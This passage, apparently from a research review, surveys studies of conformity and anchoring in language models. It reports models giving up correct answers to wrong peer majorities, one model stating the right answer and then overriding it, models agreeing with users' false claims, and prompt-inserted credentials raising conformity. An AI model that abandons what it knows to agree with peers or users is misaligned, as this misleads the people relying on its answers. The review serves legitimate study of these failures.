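A model used in medicine might see several clinicians' opinions before giving its own. Hadar Shoval, Gigi and colleagues (2025), in *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*, simulated this with GPT-4o in its ordinary chat interface. The model had to match circles, identify a brain tumour in a scan, and judge a child's emotional state from a drawing of a house, with three options for each task. GPT-4o was right every time when it answered alone. After it saw five wrong answers from peers, its accuracy was 50% on the circles, 40% on the scans and 0% on the drawings. When some of the peers were right, its accuracy was 80%, 100% and 0%.

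Hadar Shoval and colleagues conclude that conformity increases with diagnostic uncertainty, but their trial is too small to show this convincingly. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, so an observed accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. The difference between the circles and the scans could therefore be due to chance.

Besides differing in uncertainty, the tasks used different peers, who were ordinary participants for the circles, doctors for the scans and psychiatrists for the drawings. GPT-4o may therefore have been deferring to expertise. The correct answer for a drawing was also a matter of expert opinion, so disagreement from five psychiatrists gave the model some reason to change its answer. Still, the trial shows that GPT-4o could give the same answer every time when alone and yet abandon it in every attempt with peers.

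### Why the rates can't be ranked

Qwen2-7B had very different results in two of these studies. In BenchForm, when six peers gave a wrong answer, it answered wrongly on 95.1% of the questions it got right without them, the highest rate of any model tested. In Zhu and colleagues' study, it was one of the two models that conformed least on MMLU. BenchForm used reasoning puzzles, on which Qwen2-7B was right only about half the time, and its peers spoke in full sentences, which Zhu and colleagues found more persuasive than bare answers. BenchForm also used a compressed copy of the model and counted any wrong answer as conformity. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, but neither study shows how much each one did.

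GPT-4o's results are also inconsistent. It lost 24.4% of its correct answers in BenchForm and between 50% and 100% in the medical trial, even though BenchForm used one more peer.

Averages over many models have the same problem. Soffer and colleagues measured an average rate of 13.3% with seven wrong peers, while Hussain and Nielbo measured 22.8% on MMLU with four. Larger groups were more persuasive when Hussain and Nielbo changed only the group, so the lower rate with seven peers doesn't show that larger groups persuade less. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, and any of these can easily outweigh the effect of three extra peers. Comparisons within a study are much safer, since the researchers can hold everything else constant.

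The models' rate of 22.8% is lower than the 36.8% of Asch's subjects, but this doesn't mean that models are more independent. Asch's subjects could see that the majority was wrong, whereas the models often faced questions they found difficult, and their peers' answer was at least plausible. The closest equivalent to Asch's lines is probably the choice between "dread" and "excitement", where the group had no effect.

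## What makes a group more or less persuasive to a model

To test what makes a group persuasive, Hussain and Nielbo showed each of 23 models five versions of the peers' answers, keeping the question and the rest of the prompt the same. The table shows how often the models switched from a correct answer to the peers' wrong one.

| What the peers said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
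| Three wrong answers and one right one | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong answers, stated plainly | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong answers, stated with certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong answers, each with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The number of wrong peers made the largest difference. Tone, reasons and dissent had smaller effects, and other studies disagree about some of them.

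### Tone and reasons

Peers who said "I am absolutely certain the answer is A" were less persuasive than peers who stated the answer plainly. This was true on all three tests, and for at least 21 of the 23 models on each test. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models treat asserted confidence as grounds for suspicion.

Zhu and colleagues found, by contrast, that models conformed more to peers who sounded confident ("I am sure it is Kings", "Kings, of course") than to peers with a neutral tone. Hesitant peers ("I guess it's Kings") persuaded Llama-3 and Gemma2 less than neutral ones did, but persuaded Qwen2 and Mistral more.

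The two studies used different baselines. Zhu and colleagues' neutral peers often hedged, with phrases like "I think" and "in my opinion". Hussain and Nielbo's plain statements were mostly flat assertions such as "A is correct", which already sound fairly confident. Both results could be right if confidence makes a group more persuasive up to a point and overstatement then makes it less so. The studies also used different models, so checking this would require testing the full range of tones on the same models.

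Confidence also seems to help in live discussions between models. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) found that a model's influence on the others seemed to depend partly on how confident it appeared. But the more confident models were also more competent, so the others may have followed them because their answers were better. Scripted replies avoid this problem because the researcher can change the tone without changing the answer.

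The evidence that reasons persuade is weaker than it appears in the table. The one-line reason was "It aligns with the standard interpretation", which could accompany almost any answer. Adding this reason raised conformity in only 14 of the 23 models on MMLU and 12 on GPQA, about as many as we would expect if it had no effect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a good argument would persuade a model.

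Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, paired seven open-weight models and showed each one an answer and explanation written by a peer model that disagreed with it. Models often abandoned their first judgement after this single exchange, but the overall effect doesn't show how much the explanation added to the influence of the answer alone.

Laustsen and colleagues found that some models that were almost perfectly consistent on their own were among the easiest to persuade. Zhu and colleagues found that models keep the answers they are more certain of. These findings can both be true because Zhu and colleagues compared different questions put to the same model, while Laustsen and colleagues compared different models. A model could be hardest to persuade on the questions it answers with the most certainty and still be easier to persuade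 than a less certain model.

### When one peer disagrees

Replacing one of the four wrong peers with a correct dissenter lowered conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and about 16 on SimpleQA. Part of this drop probably comes from having one fewer wrong peer. Hussain and Nielbo did not test three wrong peers without a dissenter, but going from one wrong peer to four raised conformity by 11.6 points on MMLU, or about 3.9 per added peer. If every peer added the same amount, removing one would explain about half of the 7.5-point drop. If later peers add less than earlier ones, as in Asch's experiments, more of the drop is due to the dissenter.

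Soffer and colleagues found that having an ally did not make models conform less on average. When one of a model's seven peers gave the right answer, the conformity rate went from 13.3% to 14.1%, which was not a statistically significant change. Five of the 12 models conformed more with an ally, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate rose by 9.6 percentage points. In Asch's experiments with people, a single ally removed most of the errors.

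They then increased the number of correct peers, which makes the two studies easier to compare:

| Model size | No correct peers | One of seven | Two of seven | Three of seven | Four of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 billion parameters | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7–14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27–72 billion | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

With two correct peers out of seven, Soffer and colleagues' largest models conformed about 40% less than with no correct peers. Hussain and Nielbo measured a similar drop of one-third on MMLU with one correct peer out of four. Their models all had at least 14 billion parameters, so the disagreement between the studies probably comes mainly from Soffer and colleagues' smaller models, which mostly stayed with the wrong answer until the peers were almost evenly split.

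A dissenter who gives a different wrong answer reduces conformity less reliably. With one in the group, Hussain and Nielbo's models kept only 1.5 points more of their correct answers on MMLU, a gain that could be due to chance, and 14 of the 23 models kept fewer. Zhu and colleagues, however, found less conformity with a wrong dissenter, mainly in Llama-3 and Gemma2, the models that conformed most to begin with.

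The models or the group sizes could explain this difference, since both varied between the studies. The way the dissenter joined the group doesn't explain it. Zhu and colleagues added a dissenter to an intact majority, whereas Hussain and Nielbo replaced a wrong peer with one, which should have made their effect larger.

Hussain and Nielbo conclude that a dissenter helps by giving the right answer, and that breaking the group's unanimity does little by itself. This would make sense if models treat peers' answers as evidence, since a dissenter's wrong answer gives a model no extra reason to keep its own. In Asch's experiments, by contrast, most people stopped conforming even when the dissenter was further from the truth than the majority.

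### How much of the effect needs a group

A model shown a list of peers' answers might follow an answer simply because it appears in the prompt, whoever gave it. Hu and Qu (2026) tested this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* by removing the speakers. Six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered a question, read some inserted text, and answered again with their first answer still in the prompt. The table shows how many of their initially correct answers became wrong.

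| Inserted text | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| Six wrong statements from numbered people ("Person 1") | 57.4% |
| Six wrong statements with no speaker ("The answer is B") | 66.5% |
| Six wrong statements from named, chatty peers | 66.8% |
| Six wrong statements from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

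Statements with no speaker misled the models as much as statements from named peers. When the unattributed statements asserted an option that didn't exist, the loss fell to 15.2%, so extra text in the prompt doesn't fully explain the effect. The wrong answer was usually the one the model rated most likely after the right one. A randomly chosen wrong answer was slightly less effective, at 60.7%, which fits Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's finding that nearly right answers sway models more.

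Hu and Qu conclude that conformity experiments should first measure how far a model's answer moves when a statement has no speaker, and count only the extra movement with a speaker as social. This control is useful, but a statement with no named speaker can still have an implied source. In a chat, an unattributed "The answer is B" could easily be the user's correction or a line from an answer key. Either would deserve more weight than a statement from "Person 1", which may be why adding numbered people lowered the rate.

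A follow-up with two models supports this reading. The models lost 97.0% of their correct answers when the statements had no source and 98.7% when the source was an expert. They lost 52.0% when the prompt described the same statements as an unrelated random string. The supposed source therefore mattered a lot, but even text described as random changed many answers, much as irrelevant numbers can move an estimate.

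The follow-up also shows that repetition alone doesn't explain why a larger group is more persuasive. One named speaker reversed 51.3% of correct answers, and six reversed 62.7%. When the statement appeared without speakers, repeating it had the opposite effect. One line reversed 91.6% of correct answers, and six identical lines reversed 74.7%. This counts against Hu and Qu's suggestion that models may treat each repetition as more evidence. Their warning about counting agreement is still sound, because six models that share a source can produce six matching answers from one mistake.

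### Whether the group is the model's own

People conform more to groups they belong to. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, participants gave an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group (the *in-group*) and 8% when it came from another (the *out-group*), compared with about 32% when nobody mentioned groups. Soffer and colleagues tested whether group labels affect language models in the same way.

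The 12 open-weight models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included school and college science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line test, with the lines drawn as rows of equals signs. A question counted only if the model had answered it correctly when asked alone. The seven peers each gave a single letter, and the model had to reply without reasoning.

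One sentence in the prompt told the model which group it belonged to, and each peer had a label. The researchers used three pairs of groups: an arbitrary Group Blue and Group Green, AI assistants and humans, and the model's own family and GPT models. The last two columns of the table show the results when one peer, the ally, gave the right answer and came from the opposite group to the other six.

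| Grouping | Wrong in-group | Wrong out-group | Wrong in-group, right out-group ally | Wrong out-group, right in-group ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 22.5% | 2.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 20.0% | 10.2% |
| Own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 21.6% | 3.2% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 5.2% |

With unlabelled peers, the conformity rate was 13.3%. An in-group majority raised it to 16.7% on average, and an out-group majority lowered it to 7.6%. The 9.1-point gap between in-group and out-group majorities is the most certain result (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 11.5). The in-group increase over unlabelled peers is less certain (0.6 to 6.3 points). Unlike the other models, Llama-3.2-3B conformed less whenever the peers had labels of any kind.

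The labels made people about seven times as likely to follow their own group as another group, but made models only about twice as likely. The meaningless colours produced the largest gap, and swapping them changed the rates by less than a percentage point.

The models barely discounted human majorities. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to take human input seriously. Alternatively, the models may already have been treating unlabelled participants as human, so adding the label "human" changed little.

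The effect of a correct ally depended on which groups the ally and the wrong majority came from. When the majority came from the model's own group, an ally from the other group surprisingly raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. When the majority came from the other group, an ally from the model's own group lowered conformity from 7.6% to 5.2%. An ally from the same group as the majority made no significant difference in either case.

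Ignoring outsiders can't explain the increase, because a model that ignored the ally would still conform about 16.7% of the time. The model may instead be continuing a pattern. If six Blue participants say C and one Green participant says B, the label predicts the answer perfectly, so a model in Group Blue may also answer C. This would also explain why an in-group ally helps against an out-group majority, since the pattern then leads to the right answer. There is no such pattern when everyone has the same label.

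A further experiment by Soffer and colleagues suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. It replaced the groups with safety credentials, describing peers as "safety-audited" or "safety-aligned", or as lacking that status. One version of the prompt didn't mention the model's own status, so the model had no label to match. The conformity rate with a wrong majority that had credentials was still 19.6%, and adding a correct ally without credentials raised it to 28.6%. Adding the ally also raised the rate, from 18.9% to 23.8%, when the model was described as lacking credentials too.

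The models may therefore have treated a less trusted peer's support for the right answer as a reason to doubt it, or the contrast with that peer may have made the majority look more trustworthy. Having the outsider give a different wrong answer would help separate these explanations. The increase should shrink under the first explanation, because the outsider would no longer cast doubt on the right answer, but remain under the second.

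An ally makes it easier for people to resist a group. But the 1990 experiment used only unanimous groups, so it can't show whether an ally from another group would backfire for people too.

In the AI-or-human version, a correct human ally raised conformity to the AI majority by 2.5 points, although the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 5.0. This could matter if a human reviewer objects to a change that several AI reviewers have approved, and another AI decides whose comments to act on. The average backfire disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Credentials had a larger effect. The highest conformity rate in the study, 35.8%, came when the model and the wrong majority had credentials and the correct ally did not. Those credentials were only words in a prompt, so anyone who can edit the prompt could add them.

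### When the evidence is an image

Models can follow a group even when an image shows that the group is wrong. *Trust the Eye or the Crowd?* (Luo, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MM-BenchForm, an image benchmark with five protocols for different kinds of social influence. Its questions come from existing datasets such as CLEVR (scenes of simple objects) and PlotQA (charts). The tested models, including GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5V, often abandoned what the image showed and gave the same wrong answer as their peers.

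Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, used simpler images, closer to Asch's. Twelve open-weight models chose which of two lines, coloured squares or boxes of dots matched a reference. Bellina and colleagues kept only images that a model got right with near certainty on its own, then measured the probability it gave to the wrong answer after it was shown the peers' answers as text.

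With enough wrong peers, this probability came close to 100% in some models. Most models kept moving toward the group as it grew to ten peers, but a few of the larger ones levelled off at three or four, as people do. The commercial models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested on filling in missing words also made most of their shift by the fifth peer. More capable models may need fewer peers to reach their limit, but the tasks were too different to be sure.

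Breaking unanimity reduced conformity in Qwen2.5 32B, the model that Bellina and colleagues examined most closely. Conformity fell markedly when 20% of the peers were right, and almost disappeared when half were. Correct peers had a similar effect on the larger models that Soffer and colleagues tested.

Harder images produced more conformity. Bellina and colleagues varied the difficulty of the coloured squares by changing how close the wrong colour was to the reference. Across image sets of increasing difficulty, the rank correlation between difficulty and Qwen2.5 32B's conformity was 0.97, where 1 would mean that every increase in difficulty came with more conformity. The model had answered all these images correctly alone, so a perfect score without peers did not guarantee that it would resist peer influence.

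They also report that a model's confidence, which they measured by the raw score it gave the right option, had no consistent effect once they accounted for difficulty. This is weak evidence against Zhu and colleagues' result. A model's probability for an option depends on the gap between the two options' scores, so a high score for A is a poor sign of confidence if B's is nearly as high. The study also included only images that the models got right, which left less variation in confidence.

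Conformity also depended on how the prompt described the situation. Most models conformed more when it said that other participants would see their answer, as normative influence would predict, although Qwen2.5 32B did not. Conformity was higher when the peers were scientists, judges or policemen, and lower when they were children or chatbots. It also rose when the model shared a nationality, an ethnicity or an arbitrary group letter with the peers. In some models, it fell by up to about 30% when the prompt said the peers were a few metres away or had answered some minutes earlier, although these details have no obvious bearing on which colours match.

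The low influence of chatbots in Bellina and colleagues' test of different sources seems to contradict Soffer and colleagues, whose models followed AI majorities more than human ones. But Soffer and colleagues told each model that it was an AI assistant and that some participants were AI assistants "like you". Bellina and colleagues' prompt didn't give the model an identity, so the chatbots were not explicitly its own group. The word "chatbots" may also suggest a less reliable source than "AI assistants". Testing both words, with and without telling the model that it is an AI, would show whether the shared identity or the wording makes the difference.

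## Whether a model that yields has changed its mind

A conformity rate doesn't show whether a model that switches to its peers' answer was persuaded or is only repeating what they said. At least four explanations are possible, and they make different predictions:

- The model treats its peers' answers as evidence. It should move further when it is unsure, when their answer is plausible and when they seem reliable, and it should answer the same way in private as in public.
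- The model defers to the group while still representing its own answer. It should conform more when the group can see its answer, and the answer it gave up should leave traces in its internal states.
- The model acts out an experiment it has been told about. It should conform when the prompt names the experiment, even if the questions are new, and not otherwise.
- The model reproduces results it remembers from its training text. It should conform on the textbook version of the task and much less on unfamiliar content.

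Several of these could be true of the same model.

Much of the behaviour described so far fits the evidence explanation, including the preference for plausible words that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found. The models they tested also shifted more when their favourite word wasn't an option. With ten peers, the average shift was 30 percentage points when the options were the model's favourite and a word close in meaning, and 43 points when they were the close word and a partly similar one, neither of which the model had used itself. Hu and Qu found that a wrong answer presented as a retrieved reference, attributed to no one, reversed 80.4% of correct answers, about as many as a panel of professors did.

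The probability a model gives its new answer doesn't show whether it was persuaded, because a model that was only going along with the group would also give a very high probability to the answer it was about to write. In Hu and Qu's study, models gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.92 after switching to it.

### Naming the experiment

Bose tested the last two explanations with a version of Asch's line test in which five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer. The prompt presented the test as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment in some conditions and as a routine group task in others. A second version replaced the lines with strings of symbols to match, to make the content unfamiliar. The table shows the conformity rates.

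| Model | Lines, not named | Lines, named | Symbols, not named | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 39.2% |

When the prompt didn't name the experiment, conformity was near zero in all three models. Naming it raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity rate on the line task to 83.3% and left both Llama models unchanged. In its conforming responses, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct answer and then overrode it. In one, it wrote that it was following the group even though the correct line was 15 units long. A written explanation isn't a reliable guide to what caused an answer, but this one is hard to reconcile with the model having been persuaded about the lines.

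Remembering Asch's results doesn't explain the 83.3% well. His subjects gave the wrong answer in about 37% of their critical choices, so a model reproducing his results should have erred about as often. But the drop to 39.2% on the symbols suggests that familiar content contributed.

The strongest evidence for memory comes from Llama 3.3 70B. When Bose named the experiment and added an instruction describing the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, it conformed 46.2% of the time on the lines but only 3.8% on the symbols. With the same description, gpt-oss-120B conformed 96.7% of the time on the lines and 85.8% on the symbols. The two tasks differed in difficulty as well as familiarity, since the Llama models had error rates of up to 10% on the symbols even without peers.

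Alternatively, the name may work as an instruction. A model that knows nothing about Asch could read the word "conformity" in "Asch conformity experiment" as a request to conform. Bose raises this possibility and proposes testing it by giving the task a wrong name, such as an anchoring study, but hasn't yet done so. Naming Asch without using the word "conformity" would also help, because only a model that knew the experiment would know that its subjects were famous for conforming. Naming the experiment barely changed how far the same model anchored, so a name doesn't always produce the expected bias.

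The near-zero rates could reflect how easy the line test is, since a model that treats its peers as evidence has little reason to follow them when it is certain they are wrong. The rates therefore don't show that models conform only when they recognise an experiment. Hu and Qu's unattributed statements also reversed two-thirds of correct answers, with no group for the model to recognise.

### Public statements and private views

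It is easier to test for deference with a question that has no right answer, because the peers' answers give the model less information. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked six models to vote on whether a group should display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit, stated that several peers favoured the other, and described the ballot as either secret or named.

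With four peers, four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama-3.1-8B didn't conform in any condition.

The evidence explanation doesn't predict this difference, since a named ballot provides no evidence about fruit. But the difference could also come from the model acting out a role. A model asked to play an employee in a meeting may write what a cautious employee would do, just as gpt-oss-120B may have written what a subject in Asch's experiments would do. The rates are also less certain than 120 repeats per condition suggest, because five of the models ran at settings that make them give almost the same answer every time.

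Bito and colleagues also compared how the activations in Llama-3.1-70B changed when the ballot was made public and when the model was told that the peers had inspected the room. In the earlier layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. Bito and colleagues suggest that normative and informational conformity have different mechanisms, but any two sentences about different subjects would probably change the activations in different directions.

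*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) studied the gap between private and public positions in larger groups. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 copies of a model discussed a policy, such as phasing out petrol leaf blowers. In the prompts, YS gave 16 copies a private objection and four a sincere reason for support. YS also told the objectors that other people seemed to favour the policy and that they should try to fit in. Across eight models, between 64% and 94% of objectors conformed in public. When YS removed both the claim about other people and the goal of fitting in, between 52% and 92% still conformed, although the rate for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 92% to 52%.

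YS scored statements by keywords and counted neutral ones as conforming, so an objector who only asked about the timetable would count as conforming. This scoring didn't necessarily inflate the rates. In a check on GPT-4o-mini, human raters put conformity at 70%, compared with 58% from the keywords.

A bigger problem is that the prompt supplied the agents' private beliefs, and YS asked the agents for their own views only before the discussion. Any agent the discussion persuaded would still have counted as privately opposed. After the discussion, YS asked agents from three models how many members of the group privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, and the average estimates were 66% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. The agents therefore underestimated how many others agreed with them. This gives even an agent that treats its peers' views as evidence a reason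 to keep quiet or reconsider.

Conformity did not vary systematically with the authority behind the policy. YS used five levels of authority, from a few people casually mentioning the idea to an order from top leadership. Average conformity was highest (88%) at the weakest level and lowest (80%) at the next level up. A test that pooled all eight models found a significant difference between levels (p = 0.005), but six of the models showed no significant difference individually.

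YS concludes that the models respond to the presence of a norm, regardless of who is behind it. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which McKinsey persuaded models more than an intern did, and professors persuaded them more than numbered strangers did. But those experiments changed only the source, whereas each of YS's scenarios had a single level of authority, so the levels also differed in topic. That difference could have hidden an effect of authority.

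### Looking for the answer inside the model

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) searched the activations of open-weight models for a fact that the original answer depended on. Their questions take two steps. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a model has to identify the country as Spain and then recall that its capital is Madrid. After the model answers, three scripted peers all say Rome. The word "Spain" never appears in the conversation, so if the model switches to Rome while its activations still indicate Spain, it is representing a premise of the answer it gave up.

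Ni and Zou read the premise with the *Jacobian lens*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of asking a model how many legs the web-spinning animal has. The lens shows "spider" although the word is in neither the question nor the answer, and replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

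At the point where the model began its second answer, Ni and Zou checked whether the premise was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens, out of at least 128,000. Their score is

retention = share of readings with the original premise in the top 100 − share with an unrelated place in the top 100

averaged over layers they had chosen in advance. A score of 0 means that Spain was no more present than an unrelated country. They also ran a version that hid the model's first answer from it.

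| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Retention | Gave in, first answer hidden | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The premise clearly survived in three of the models when the first answer was visible, and in all four when it was hidden. On the same questions, retention after giving in was 89% of its level with agreeing peers for Qwen3.5-4B. The figure was 52% for Qwen3.6-27B, 28% for Gemma and 6% for Llama.

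The premise also appeared when the model had never answered the question before, so the model can work it out from the question rather than only recalling it from its first answer. "Dissent" is therefore too strong a word, because a model might work out Spain whenever it reads about the Sagrada Familia, whatever it then concludes about the capital.

One control suggests that this doesn't happen automatically. When a coordinator told the models to report a particular answer whatever they believed, the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the others. These models were only following an instruction, so a low score is not evidence of a sincere change of mind.

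Ni and Zou then tested whether the premise could still affect the answer by strengthening its pattern in models that had given in. At the most effective strength, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated place. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%, which is much weaker evidence. Strengthening the pattern had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

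Ni and Zou don't claim that a model believes a premise it represents, and they list several other limits. Retention depends heavily on the cut-off. With the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, it is 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the other models. The test also covers only facts that a model reliably knows, which were 3% to 9% of the collection. Three of the models never gave in on questions about capitals, so their results come from questions about birthplaces and universities. Models that gave in also represented the place behind their peers' answer, though only slightly in Llama, so their internal states don't point only to the original answer.

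Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, reached a seemingly opposite result by reading the answer from the model's activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly with high confidence, and added arguments from three other models for the same wrong option. It switched its answer on 76% of the questions. A simple classifier, trained to read the correct option from the activations when there were no such arguments, was right only 19% of the time when they were added. Guessing would give 25%, so the signal had turned toward the wrong answer rather than just fading. The change was complete by layer 18 of 32.

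This apparent change of mind may not be real, because the classifier read the activations just before the model wrote its answer, when they may mainly reflect what it is about to say. Ni and Zou first tried a similar reading on models that a coordinator had told which letter to report, and it never ranked the model's own letter first in 1,000 cases. Since it missed answers known to be insincere, this kind of reading can't establish that a switch was sincere.

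RLHF in the title stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Base models, which haven't had this training, gave in at least as often as instruction-tuned ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, in line with Zhu and colleagues' results.

The clearest internal evidence of deference comes from conversations with one user. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied attention heads, the components of each attention layer, in twelve open-weight models. Many of the heads that responded most strongly to false statements were also among the most responsive when a user asserted something false. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised how often it agreed with false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%. The heads apparently make the model less likely to agree with a user's false claim, and they carry a signal that the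 claim is wrong even when the model agrees with it. Whether they do the same when several peers make the claim has not been tested.

### When following the group is rational

Even a sincere change of mind can be a mistake, and a model that follows a wrong majority may have reasoned well. The formula for how far Gemma should have trusted a single adviser extends to several peers. Suppose a question has two options, the model is right with probability p, and n peers who each have accuracy a all disagree with it. If their errors are independent of one another and of the model's, then

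odds that the model is right = p ÷ (1 − p) × [(1 − a) ÷ a]ⁿ

A model that is 95% confident starts with odds of 19 to 1. Each disagreeing peer with 70% accuracy multiplies those odds by 3/7. After three such peers, the odds are about 1.5 to 1 and the model should keep its answer. After four, the odds are 0.64 to 1 and it should switch. Peers with 50% accuracy should have no effect, however many there are.

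The peers' independence matters as much as their accuracy. If all four had copied one source, they would count as one peer, and the model should remain 89% confident. With more than two options, the peers only have to give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, even if that is less than half the time.

Models don't follow this rule closely. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much of a model's initial preference survives when the prompt proposes another answer. The rule gives that preference a weight of 1, but in nine models doing arithmetic the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. A weight of 0.4 turns initial odds of 9 to 1 into about 2.4 to 1 before the model has counted the new evidence. On logic problems, models also adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check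 them. They may have checked answers only when asked to, so this could be carelessness as easily as deference.

Experiments with scripted peers can't show whether a model judged the group well. The researcher chooses the peers' answers, so they have no accuracy of their own, and the prompt usually gives the model no way to tell how reliable or independent they are. Most conformity rates also count only cases where the group is wrong. Suppose that when the peers all agree, they are right 95% of the time and the model alone is right 70% of the time. Always following them would raise the model's accuracy by 25 percentage points, but its conformity rate would be 100%. Adding cases where the group is right helps, but the researcher still decides how often the group is right.

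Kumaran and colleagues came closer by stating their adviser's accuracy, and Gemma still gave disagreement too much weight. A better test for groups would use real answers from other models and tell the model how often those models are right and how often they make the same mistakes. It would then compare the model's final accuracy with what the formula could achieve.

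## Whether larger models resist more

Larger models often resist anchors and peers better than smaller ones, but size itself may have little effect. Larger models usually know more, and if models treat other people's judgements as evidence, those that know more should need that evidence less. Weak models also answer erratically, which can make them look more or less biased than they are.

### Anchoring in small and large models

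On SynAnchors, the share of questions with an anchoring effect falls from 60.5% for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 27.3% for GPT-4o. It also falls with size within model families, where training is more similar. Qwen2.5's share falls to 40.0% at seven billion parameters, and Llama's falls from 57.1% at one billion to 34.7% at eight billion. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased.

Models of similar size differ a lot. Among the four models with seven or eight billion parameters, shares range from 34.7% for Llama to 51.1% for Mistral. This spread is wider than the gap between GPT-4o-mini (37.0%) and GPT-4o, whose sizes OpenAI has not published. The two models with the lowest shares, 22% and 25%, are both reasoning models, so their results may reflect reasoning more than size.

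Larger models resist anchoring better mainly when the anchor is irrelevant. Irrelevant anchors affected the two smallest models on 61% to 68% of questions and GPT-4o on 12.8%. The gap is much smaller with relevant anchors, which affected Llama-3.2-1B on 47.7% of questions and GPT-4o on 36.7%. Mistral-7B was affected most, on 63.0%. Anchoring may not explain all of the difference with irrelevant anchors, because the added sentence itself may disturb small models more.

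Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment with prior scores doesn't fit the pattern of larger models resisting more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 lowered their scores the most, while Llama-3.1-8B barely changed its own.

### Why GPT-3.5 looked less biased than GPT-4

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion from Huang and colleagues. They found that two stronger models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were more consistently biased than GPT-3.5.

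The 62 questions came from the forecasting app that Yasseri and Reher had studied. One asked for Tesla's share price at 1 p.m. the following Tuesday. Every prompt included a first hint, in this case the price at the same time a week earlier ($334.34). The control condition gave only this hint, and the other two added either a low second hint (that day's lowest price, $326.00) or a high one (that day's highest, $343.55). Each model answered 30 times in each condition.

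The second hints were facts like these in 42 questions and forecasts by named people in 12. In the remaining eight, the first hint was barely relevant to the question. Lou and Sun checked whether estimates were higher with the high hint than with the low one. Across the first 54 questions and three models, they count 11 exceptions in 162 comparisons, nine from GPT-3.5, though their tables seem to contain 14, ten from GPT-3.5. Lou and Sun conclude that anchoring is weaker in GPT-3.5.

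But an effect can be less consistent without being weaker. Suppose the high hint raises two models' estimates by 10 on average, but one model's answers have a standard deviation of 2 and the other's 40. With 30 answers per condition, chance typically changes the difference between the two averages by about 0.5 for the steady model and 10 for the erratic one. The steady model will almost always show the effect, while the erratic model will appear to move in the wrong direction about one time in six, even though the hint affects both equally.

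GPT-3.5 was the most erratic of the three. On one question, where the hints were 32 million apart, its answers moved 4.9 million in the wrong direction. In the control condition, its answers had a standard deviation of 14 million, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o each gave the same answer 30 times.

We can compare the size of the effect by dividing each published shift by the gap between the two hints, which gives a rough anchoring index. The table uses medians so that a few extreme answers don't distort the comparison.

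| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with (almost) identical answers in all 30 control runs, out of 54 | 15 | 44 | 34 |
| Median index, factual second hints (42 questions) | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Median index, forecasts by named people (12 questions) | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

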